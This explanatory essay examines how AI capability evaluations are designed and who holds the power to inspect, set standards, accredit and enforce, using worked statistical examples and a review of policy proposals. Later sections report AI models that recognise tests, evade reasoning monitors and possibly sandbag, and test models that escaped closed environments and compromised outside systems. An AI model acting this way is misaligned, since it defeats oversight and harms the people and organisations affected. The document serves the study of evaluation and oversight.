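# Who Should Set AI Capability Measurement Standards, and How Inspection Powers Relate to Standard-Setting

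## What is a measurement standard for AI capabilities, and who has a part in it?

A measurement standard for AI capabilities is a shared rule for finding out what an AI model can do. It covers which ability to test, how to run the test, how to report the result and what result should trigger action. Public bodies in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom now examine the most advanced models, some under legal powers and some by agreement with the companies that build them. The measurement rules often come from others, and on several points nobody has written any. It is therefore easy to confuse who may inspect an AI company with who decides what counts as a dangerous finding.

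The basic tool is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, especially anything that could cause serious harm. To test hacking, for example, an evaluator might give a model 100 "capture the flag" tasks, in which it has to break into a computer system and retrieve a secret string of text, the flag. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the first year of testing at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, explains that the format is useful because tasks can range from simple exercises to long chains of steps, and a computer can score them by checking whether the model found the flag.

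Suppose the model brings back 38 flags. Whether that should worry anyone depends on choices that people made before and after the test.

### Four decisions behind one number

Someone has to choose which ability to measure, such as hacking, help with pathogens or skill at persuasion. If they choose hacking, they must also choose which kind. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the others. Its staff therefore start with "risk models", which trace how an ability could lead to real harm, and look for tests that match. The choice of what to measure is only partly technical. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups reminded the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluation standards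 "define what gets measured, how it gets measured". Abdu and Jacobs (2026) go further in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, arguing that evaluation design hides political decisions about whose harms matter.

The next part is the test protocol, which specifies the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the grading. Seemingly minor choices here can change the score substantially. Suppose the model always solves 30 of the 100 tasks, never solves another 30, and has a 20% chance of solving each of the remaining 40 on any attempt. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 38 (30, plus a fifth of 40). If it gets ten independent attempts and a task counts as solved when any of them succeeds, its chance on each of the 40 uncertain tasks rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the total rises to about 66. If the evaluator instead requires success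 on most of the ten attempts, the total falls to about 30.

The same model produced each figure. An attacker who can retry freely cares about the 66, while a firm that wants dependable help with its security testing should look at the 30. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) therefore tells evaluators to choose the counting method that fits what they want to know, and to document it. The network has ten members, including the EU, the US and the UK.

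Protocols also have to cover elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's best performance. They can write better prompts, supply software tools, give the model extra training on similar problems or ask the developer for a version without safeguards. With too little elicitation, a capable model can look harmless. Evaluators can also overstate a model's abilities if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, using a handful of tasks for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 100 hacking tasks, that leaves only 20 to 30 for the final score.

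Evaluators have not settled how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, elicitation aims to bring out the full range of abilities that someone could likely attain, and developers must at least match the skill of the misusers they are worried about. The network treats a model's upper limit as only one possible target. It also notes that giving every model the same prompt makes for a clean comparison, but a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. I suspect no protocol can remove this conflict entirely.

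Then somebody has to report the result. If the tasks are a random sample from a wider class of hacking problems, a score of 38 out of 100 has a margin of error of nine or ten points either way. Evaluators calculate such margins differently. In a February 2026 report, NIST used data from 22 leading models to test a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. It found that in many cases the method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

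Reporting also means deciding how much to disclose. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, makes maximum transparency the default, so that outsiders can judge a test's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. The AI Security Institute lists this as an open question, because a full account of how testers drew out a dangerous ability may help others do the same. Failures need more careful reporting than successes, because capturing a flag in a hacking test proves that the model can do it, whereas missing one may only reflect weak elicitation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states more generally that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically a lower bound on the harm a model could do.

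The last decision is the capability threshold, the level of capability at which a duty or restriction begins to apply. Suppose the threshold is 40 flags and the developer reports 38, with a plausible range of about 29 to 47. The model could be on either side of the threshold. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve the margin of error, but at the same score the range would still include 40. A usable threshold therefore needs a protocol and a rule for which party the uncertainty counts against when the result is too close to call.

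There is less written guidance on how to judge whether a result crosses a threshold. In its early account, the AI Security Institute hoped eventually to tie each threshold to a set of evaluations and to define in advance which results would exceed it. It also said that a shared standard for thresholds had yet to be established. The network's 2026 guidance covers prompts, trials and logs in detail, but its members left the interpretation of results out of scope. Signatories of the EU code set their criteria for acceptable risk in their own safety frameworks, the documents in which developers state which capabilities they test for, at what thresholds, and what they will do on reaching them.

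### Who is fit to run the test

All of this depends on a tester who knows how to break into a computer and has no stake in the result. A developer's own security team may be the most competent testers available but still have an interest in the result, and an official with no such interest may not be able to tell a weak prompt from a strong one.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* has the most concrete criteria of the documents discussed so far. It lists as indications of expertise a PhD or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, authorship of a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. Outside evaluators also need proper information security, and they count as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and the developer does not control their conclusions. The definition does not specify how large a fee would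 make an evaluator financially dependent.

The developer also has to find the evaluator. If an early search turns up nobody qualified (the code's example is a public call open for 20 business days), the developer may go ahead without one, as long as it accounts for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This allowance is sensible in a young field with few testers, but it also gives considerable weight to the developer's view of who is qualified.

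### Four powers

Inspection power is the authority, by law or by agreement, to obtain documents, get access to a model, or have it tested. Standard-setting power is the authority to decide the measurement standard that others must use or be judged by. Accreditation applies to the testers. The *Glossary* on StandardsPortal.org, a US reference site, defines it as a third party's formal statement that an organisation is competent to carry out specific checking tasks. Enforcement is the power to impose consequences, such as a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

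Older industries usually divide these powers among several bodies. In a text on ordinary product testing, NIST describes organisations that test and certify products, a third party that accredits those organisations, and usually a government agency that recognises the accreditor. Accreditation, which is easily confused with certification, assesses the tester rather than the product. The AI Security Institute thought the science too young for anyone to certify an AI model as safe, but it is still possible to check whether a tester is competent.

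The table shows who typically holds what. Individual laws depart from it.

| | Inspect | Set standards | Accredit auditors | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests its own models | For itself, in its safety framework | No, but often chooses its auditor | Only over its own releases |
| Auditor | Yes, by contract or licence | Rarely, though it may choose tests where no standard exists | No | No, it reports |
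| Standards body | No | Yes, usually voluntary ones | Rarely | No |
| Supervisor | Yes, by law or agreement | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only if a law allows it |
| Legislature | Rarely, through hearings | Can write rules or delegate the task | Decides who may | Creates penalties for others to impose |

An auditor is an outside organisation that checks a developer against a standard and reports what it finds. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes these assessments as a way to confirm developers' claims, add methodological independence and supplement developers' own expertise. The American FRONTIER Act uses the term "independent verification organization" (IVO) for an auditor that the government licenses to assess the largest developers.

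A supervisor is a public body that inspects developers, whether or not it can make rules or punish anyone. The term covers the EU AI Office, which has legal powers over developers; UK AISI, which has no regulatory powers; and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and had become CAISSI by November 2026.

Some reformers would give several powers to one body. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed an EU group of independent experts that would publish evaluation standards, vet outside evaluators and audit results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" that would set standards for audit firms, accredit them and fine them for serious violations. The first body's standards would cover how to test models and who may do it, while the second's would mainly cover how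 auditors should behave. An audit firm could follow all of the second body's conduct rules and still have to guess how many attempts to allow a model at a hacking task.

### Voluntary standards, standards in law and binding rules

A standards body is an organisation that writes technical standards by consensus, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or Europe's CEN-CENELEC. Most of these standards are voluntary. World trade law also distinguishes technical regulations, which are mandatory, from standards, which the US International Trade Administration notes are voluntary.

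If a standards body publishes the rule "allow ten attempts at each task" and no law or contract mentions it, a developer that allows one attempt breaks no law or contract. If a statute requires developers to evaluate their models and treats anyone who follows the published standard as having done so, the developer may still allow one attempt, but it has to persuade the regulator that one was enough. EU lawyers call this arrangement a presumption of conformity. The EU's code of practice gives developers a reason to comply in the same way, although a standards body didn't write it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the presumption a strong incentive to sign the code, since signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance by another route. The rule becomes fully binding when a legislature, or a regulator with rule-making power,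 requires ten attempts and attaches a penalty.

Testing can be legally required before there is an agreed method. Paskov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the EU was the only jurisdiction that required evaluations of the riskiest general-purpose models, and that no standards existed for the quality of those evaluations. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* offered voluntary practices for comment and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In August, NIST was still inviting comment on the definitions of testing and evaluation in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The international network's guidance covers automated tests, mostly question-and-answer ones, and refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents (models that use tools and act over many steps), such as the hacking tasks.

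Abdu and Jacobs think the AI field develops standards and evaluations in the wrong order. In other technologies, they write, people deliberate over a standard and then use evaluations to check against it, but in AI the evaluations come first and take the place of an agreed standard. Because there are many tests and little consensus on what each is suited for, a company can choose the ones that make it look good.

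Better access to a model does not settle how its capabilities should be measured. Suppose a supervisor has all the access it could ask for, including the model without its safeguards, the developer's logs, and a generous computing budget. Its staff run the 100 tasks with ten attempts each and count 66 flags, while the developer allowed one attempt per task and counted 38. Neither has made a mistake, but the supervisor has no agreed rule for deciding which figure counts or whether either is too high.

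## How much do the measurement rules change what an inspection finds?

The test protocol can change an inspector's verdict on the same model. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each hacking task on any one attempt, its attempts are independent, and a law requires extra safeguards for any model that solves 20% of the tasks. With one attempt per task, the model solves about 5% of them, well below the threshold. If it gets ten attempts per task and needs only one success, it solves about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), twice the threshold.

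The model scores below the threshold with four attempts (18.5%) and above it with five (22.6%). Whoever sets the number of attempts in the protocol therefore decides whether the law applies to this model, without changing the threshold that the legislature debated.

The calculation is correct only if the attempts are independent. If the model always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the others, ten attempts still give 5%. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, so evaluators have to measure how much retrying helps because they can't work it out from a single-attempt score.

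UK AISI's May 2026 results for a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, look a lot like the example. The model was tested on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. It completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. If the true success rate on the second range were 30%, a tester who made only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of reporting that it was still unsolved. Even with ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

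### Who bears the doubt

Sampling error can leave the verdict uncertain, as it did for the model with 38 flags. If a model scores 20% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or four percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 12% to 28%, so the score can't settle whether the model's true rate is above or below a 20% threshold.

The table compares three possible rules for settling such cases, each applied to the same 100-task test. The last two columns show how often each rule errs on a model well below the threshold and on one well above it.

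| Rule | Score that triggers action | Chance of flagging a model whose true rate is 10% | Chance of missing a model whose true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act unless the whole interval is below 20% | 14 or more | About 12% | Well under 0.1% |
| Take the score at face value | 20 or more | About 0.2% | About 1% |
| Act only if the whole interval is above 20% | 29 or more | Practically zero | About 38% |

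Under the last rule, a model 50% more capable than the law allows would go undetected more than a third of the time. Paskov and colleagues warn that tests can miss meaningful capabilities in this way when they have too little statistical power, meaning too small a chance of detecting an effect that exists.

Evaluators already use rules of this kind, though usually for other purposes. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, a leaderboard for an exam of 2,700 expert-level questions, counts one model as better than another only if the lower end of its 95% interval is above the upper end of the other's. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, where a wrong ranking does little harm. Applying the same rule to a danger threshold would produce something close to the last row of the table.

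OpenAI did the opposite with Astra, then an upcoming model. It announced that preliminary test results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, so it counted the uncertainty against itself. But it did so by choice, and the threshold includes no number. A model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Even before running a test, two competent inspectors could disagree about how many systems are "many" or which ones count as hardened.

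### Budgets and time limits

A model that works through a problem step by step uses tokens, the chunks of text it reads and writes, and every test protocol limits how many it can use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied how changing that limit affects results. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also included earlier UK AISI data on hacking, which brought the total to 12 models.

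In the main experiment, each model made five separate runs at every task under each of two conditions. After each submission, the model learned whether its answer was right in one condition and received only an acknowledgement in the other. It could keep submitting until its budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens ran out. The budget for Humanity's Last Exam was 5 million tokens, about 78 times the usual published limit of 64,000.

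Bigger budgets raised scores substantially in hacking, mathematics and command-line work and on Humanity's Last Exam, but less elsewhere. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark in the main experiment. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and the software engineering benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Whether a tester should provide feedback probably depends on the danger being tested for. A hacker usually learns quickly whether a break-in has worked, while somebody following a model's laboratory instructions might wait weeks to find out.

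In the study, newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, so a fixed small budget can understate each generation by more than the last. A supervisor that keeps last year's protocol to keep results comparable could therefore miss much of the progress it is supposed to track. The study's mathematics benchmark was limited to 12 tasks, but its methods were deliberately simple, and a tester who tailored tools to each benchmark might get higher scores from the same models.

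Token budgets differ widely even within one institution. When the AI Security Institute compared open and closed models, it allowed five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The hacking data that McFadyen and colleagues used came from 71 tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens, twenty times as much. Comparing models takes less compute with the smaller cap, but the larger one brings results closer to the limit of what a model can do.

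The institute's hardest test shows how much a cap could matter. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

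A cap of 50 million tokens would have turned at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes into failures. A 24-hour time limit would have let at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs finish but cut off at least half of GPT-6 Astra's. An inspector using that limit might have reported a large gap in ability between two models that both solve the range given enough time.

The set-up also introduced errors in both directions. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", and better tools or more money might have improved them. But a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended, one of Windows' built-in protections was off, and no human defenders were watching the network. The "floor" is a claim about the models' ability and doesn't apply to their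 chances against a real company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security design, cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

### Tools, refusals and wording

Evaluators also choose the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, warns on its page for *SWE-bench Verified*, a well-known programming benchmark, that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Higher scores after the upgrade could come from better models, the better scaffold, or both.

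Time pressure affects how thoroughly a model gets tested. In an early account of its testing, the AI Security Institute described three tiers: light automated tests that take a few days, standard tests with some manual work that take one to two weeks, and the deepest tests, which take several weeks. The institute used the light tests to decide whether a model went on to the next tier, although it had low confidence that these tests captured a model's most advanced abilities. It listed as an open question how often a light test clears a model that a deeper one would have flagged.

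Refusals can distort a score too. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which rates the complexity of its own test items, reports that the plain versions of Anthropic's models refused at least once on 22 of 51 items. The refusals clustered on the most complex items, including 8 of the 10 hardest. A tester who counts refusals as failures would conclude that the models are weakest where the test is hardest, when they may not have tried. The researchers therefore tested two versions of three models. They also found that a larger budget would have made no noticeable difference on this exam, so the budget effect does not appear on every test.

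A tester who gets past a model's refusals may learn something that an ordinary test misses. Paskov and colleagues criticised Meta's safety tests of Llama 3 because they measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, but not what it would do after someone cheaply trained away its safeguards. Anyone can download and retrain the model, so the second measurement better reflects the risk.

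The wording and format of the questions can also change what an inspection finds. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 easy multiple-choice science questions in 32 configurations, varying the phrasing, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. It examined whether the questions that are hard for a model in one configuration are also hard for it in general. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, a single configuration had a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model. Averaging all 32 raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing. Some of the models were very small, and a frontier model might be more consistent, but a supervisor would have to check.

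*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes two checks that a standard could require. One repeats an identical prompt and measures how much the model's choices vary. The other changes details that should be irrelevant and tests whether the choices change. A model can pass the first check and fail the second, in which case its consistent score applies only to one phrasing of the question.

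### When the grading is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the grader can recognise a right answer. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on Epoch's page, has 500 problems from real open-source software projects. For each one, a model gets a bug report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 after three experts reviewed each candidate problem, and it became a standard industry measure of programming ability.

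OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports the company's new audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a valid fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

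Those 59.4% come to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If no model could pass any of the 82 fairly, the highest score a model could fairly earn would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The grader could therefore have caused much of the apparent slowdown in progress.

Another fault, models' exposure to the answers during training, pushed scores up. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google for signs of this exposure. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on knowledge of the project's later release notes.

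An inspector can't assume that the two errors cancel. The faulty tests penalise any model that writes a correct but unexpected fix, while leaked answers give the most help to the models that saw the most of them. The audit also looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that reject good answers than tests that accept bad ones. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder leaks.

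### One success or no failures

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measures how often strong models fail at easy tasks, using 544 prompts and 18 models. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and most people would find them simple. In one, the model is given a picture and must say how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

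The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when any success within a family was enough, and averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Some of that gap is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent tries all right only about 89% of the time. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one of five models had previously failed, so the test probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

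One success is enough to prove that a model has a dangerous ability, such as capturing a flag in a hacking test, but a safeguard should pass only if it holds on every attempt. If a filter stops 97% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A developer that reported 97% for either the ability or the safeguard would understate the danger.

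### Models that recognise a test

Inspection results can also mislead if the model can tell that it is being tested, much as some carmakers' software once recognised emissions tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, one of the main places testers look for those signs.

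A model may notice that it is being tested and still do its best, so awareness doesn't prove underperformance. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's scores fell slightly on one group of biology tests and worries about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but he says the worry comes more from his general concern than from those scores. The evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere when the model can tell whether it is being tested.

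If a model did hold back, many of the usual remedies would fail. In the worked example, ten attempts raised the score from 5% to 40% because each attempt was a fresh chance to succeed. A model that holds back on one attempt will probably hold back on all ten, and a larger budget or a narrower margin of error would only make the wrong score look more reliable. Extra training on similar tasks might bring out the hidden ability, but inspectors need deep access to the model to do that. A standard could at least require testers to report, alongside the score, any signs that the model was aware of being tested.

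### Which choices are scientific

Some of these choices have answers that do not depend on anyone's preferences. Paskov and colleagues distinguish internal validity, which is whether a result is true within the test, from external validity, which is whether it holds outside. Engineers could establish that SWE-bench Verified's tests rejected correct fixes. Statisticians can calculate how wide an interval is, and testers can check whether a score is still rising at 50 million tokens. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is should be able to agree on these answers.

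Setting the threshold and the tolerance for missed dangers requires a value judgment. A statistician can calculate every error rate in the table above but has no technical reason to prefer one row to another. The first row burdens some harmless models but misses almost no dangerous ones, and the last row does the reverse. Choosing between them means weighing delays for developers and their customers against harm to people who had no part in the decision.

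Setting the computing budget involves a factual question about how much scores rise with spending and a policy question about how much protection the public is owed. McFadyen and colleagues note that the high end of the range shows what well-resourced actors could achieve, while the low end shows what people with less could do. At the price of the Zero Energy runs, 2.5 million tokens cost about $6, while the median successful run cost $168. Whether the law should protect against an attacker who gives up after $6 or one who would spend thousands is a policy question. The factual and policy questions are even harder to separate when developers disagree about what to measure, as with their rival measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

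Skill at testing gives an evaluator authority on the facts but no special standing on other questions, such as where to set thresholds. The AI Security Institute similarly said in an early account that governments have a significant role in setting thresholds, as 27 countries and the EU had recognised at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But officials can't set them alone, because a legislature that wants to miss almost no dangerous models needs someone to tell it how many test tasks that requires.

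McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report capability as a curve, showing the score at each computing budget, instead of a single number. This would make the work easier to divide, because testers could publish the curve with its margins of error and whoever answers to the public could decide which point on it should trigger action. When a developer reports one score at one budget, it has already made part of that decision by choosing the budget.

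## What can an inspector do when it cannot set the measurement rules?

In the worked example, a supervisor counted 66 flags on a model for which the developer had reported 38, and neither had made a mistake. The supervisor has no power to decide how many attempts a fair test allows, but it can still try to give its finding some effect. It can hold the developer to its own safety framework, borrow someone else's published standard, or publish its own method and hope that others adopt it. It can also let individual findings build up into an expectation, or pass them to a body that can act.

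### Using somebody else's rules

An inspector can hold a developer to its own safety framework, which already exists and which the developer can't claim not to know. But the developer also set the standard in it. Suppose one company's framework requires extra safeguards at 40 flags and its rival's at 60, and the inspector measures both companies' models at 50. If neither company has added the safeguards, the inspector can tell the stricter one that it has broken its promise, but it has no complaint against the laxer one, although the two models are equally capable.

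A House of Commons committee encountered the same problem when it took evidence on AI safety in 2026. Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models. But companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Vague wording also protects developers, because it leaves them room to dispute whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, refers to "many" hardened systems.

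An outside standard would treat rivals alike, but inspectors often have little to adopt beyond NIST's voluntary guidance, especially for testing agents. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. Older methods check the final booking, which can look right even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way. An inspector using such a method would miss the mistake and give the agent a good score.

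### Findings that turn into rules

An inspector can publish its own method where no standard exists. The UK's AI Security Institute made its testing platform, Inspect, open source in 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Shared software makes it easier for developers and other governments to run a test the same way, but nobody has to use it, and those who do can still allow a model one attempt where the institute would allow ten. Publishing the method may also help a developer train its model for the test.

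Individual judgments can also acquire some force without anyone passing a rule. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, issued a guide to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. The law firm Steptoe reports in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that the OCC said the guide set no enforceable standards or new expectations, and that it did not expect banks to apply the guide to themselves. But examiners may refer to it during examinations. Another law firm, Jones Day, told banks in *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) that the guide previews how examiners will judge them and suggested they check whether their paperwork is adequate, so a bank that takes this advice will be following the guide before any examiner asks it to.

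The OCC has this effect because existing law lets it penalise banks. An AI inspector without such powers has to rely on repetition. If it tells five developers that one attempt per task is too few, the sixth may well allow more. Problems arise when someone tries to punish a developer for refusing to follow this advice.

### Fair notice

Under the US legal principle of fair notice, an agency generally can't punish a company for breaking a rule the company had no reasonable way of knowing about. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside a regulator's findings against the broadcaster Fox over isolated swear words on live television, because the regulator had announced a stricter approach in 2004, in a ruling about a different programme, and then applied it to Fox broadcasts from 2002 and 2003.

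An agency can lose on these grounds even when its reading of the rules is acceptable. In a 1995 case between General Electric and the Environmental Protection Agency, a federal appeals court accepted the agency's interpretation of its own regulation as permissible but threw out the fine because General Electric could not have worked out that interpretation in advance.

Suppose a statute requires "adequate" evaluation without defining it. A regulator fines the developer that reported 38 flags because an inspector who allowed ten attempts found 66. The developer will reply that nobody told it to allow ten, and it might well win. Regulators usually solve this by announcing the expectation and punishing only later breaches, but then the developer whose model exposed the gap goes unpunished. Companies release new models every few months, so the rule could easily arrive a model generation late.

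An inspector can give fair notice without publishing the test. A driving examiner can tell candidates which skills they need without revealing the route. A supervisor could likewise announce the number of attempts, the token budget and the threshold but keep the tasks secret, so that developers know the rule but can't train on the answers. Fair notice also restricts punishment much more than warnings, so an inspector with no agreed standard can still tell a minister what it found.

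### Passing the finding on

Some inspectors depend on others to act. The US air accident investigator, for example, cannot enforce its recommendations. A referral can lead to a penalty only if the body that receives it has the legal power to impose one and the developer has broken a rule.

In Britain, the second requirement is a serious obstacle. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords in October 2025, said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and that laws on data protection, competition and equality already apply (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A regulator could use those laws against a bank whose chatbot discriminates between customers. But if an inspector finds that an unreleased model can break into company networks, there may be no law to apply, because nobody has put the model to use yet.

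### Wills's case for supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills recommends giving inspectors far more freedom through supervision, which he defines as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. The idea comes from banking, where supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at all levels, evaluate new products before launch and require changes when they see a worrying pattern.

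For AI, Wills would start with a law that prohibits certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports on safety measures and test results, and they could ask for more information or sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to the others. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. A trigger based on computing power would let officials start inspecting before anyone had agreed how to test a model's hacking ability.

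His main argument is that many of the most serious AI risks are still speculative and the technology changes quickly, so rigid rules would probably go out of date. Supervisors can build expertise first and tighten their oversight later. They can also learn about abilities that a company has discovered but not announced, and about how it uses its models internally. Discretion also makes the system harder to game, because a company can prepare for a fixed test more easily than for an unexpected question.

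One objection is that discretion without published rules is unaccountable. Suppose a supervisor approves one company's model with 66 flags and holds back a rival's with 60. It may have a good reason, such as the rival's weaker safeguards. But if it has never stated a test or a threshold, the rival, a court and the public will find it hard to tell whether the decision was sound or simply favoured the first company.

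Wills acknowledges much of this. His list of drawbacks includes arbitrary or biased decisions, companies that don't know how to comply, and officials who defer too much to an industry that can offer them far higher salaries. In the article behind the post, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he accepts that supervisors can hold real power with limited accountability. He would therefore use supervision only where no other approach can achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could work. He thinks the leading AI developers meet these conditions.

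Wills's precedents are less helpful on measurement. He cites aviation, nuclear power and drug safety as well as banking, but supervisors in those industries also have extensive rules and established measures. A bank supervisor who distrusts a bank's accounts can point to its capital ratio, while an AI supervisor who distrusts a score of 38 has nothing comparable. Wills could reply that the ratio came later, since US examiners judged banks' capital case by case for decades before regulators introduced numerical minimums in 1981. But the examiners' discretion eventually needed standard-setting power behind it. An appeals court struck down one regulator's demand for more capital in 1983, and Congress responded by giving the agencies explicit authority to set minimum levels.

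A supervisor can be accountable before its rules are complete. According to the Society for Computers and Law, the Commons committee thinks companies and the public should be told who decides the limits, what the decision is based on, how to contest it and who responds to a breach. A supervisor could largely meet these demands by publishing reasons for each decision and allowing appeals, even while its tests were still changing.

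### Rule-writers that cannot inspect

A body that writes rules but has no power to inspect sees mainly what developers choose to disclose, so it can't easily tell whether a rule works or whether anyone follows it.

For instance, a rule-writer might sensibly require developers to run hacking tests on closed networks. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its models had reached the internet from supposedly closed tests and compromised three organisations' systems. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. Anthropic reviewed its tests only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. A rule-writer who saw only the scores would not have known that the networks were open.

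Legislators without a testing arm can also write definitions that nobody knows how to measure. In September 2026, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. To apply that definition, an inspector would have to decide which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow and what score shows that an AI can subvert an authority. The inspector would therefore write much of the standard.

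Some agencies both test products and set the standards for them. The Associated Press gives the example of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. If the tests reveal a type of injury that the current standard does not cover, the agency can revise the standard. Neither the US nor the UK gives its AI testers both powers.

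### CAISI and the White House

CAISI is part of NIST, within the US Commerce Department. Its work includes testing foreign models and managing voluntary agreements under which American developers let it examine theirs, but no statute sets out these responsibilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

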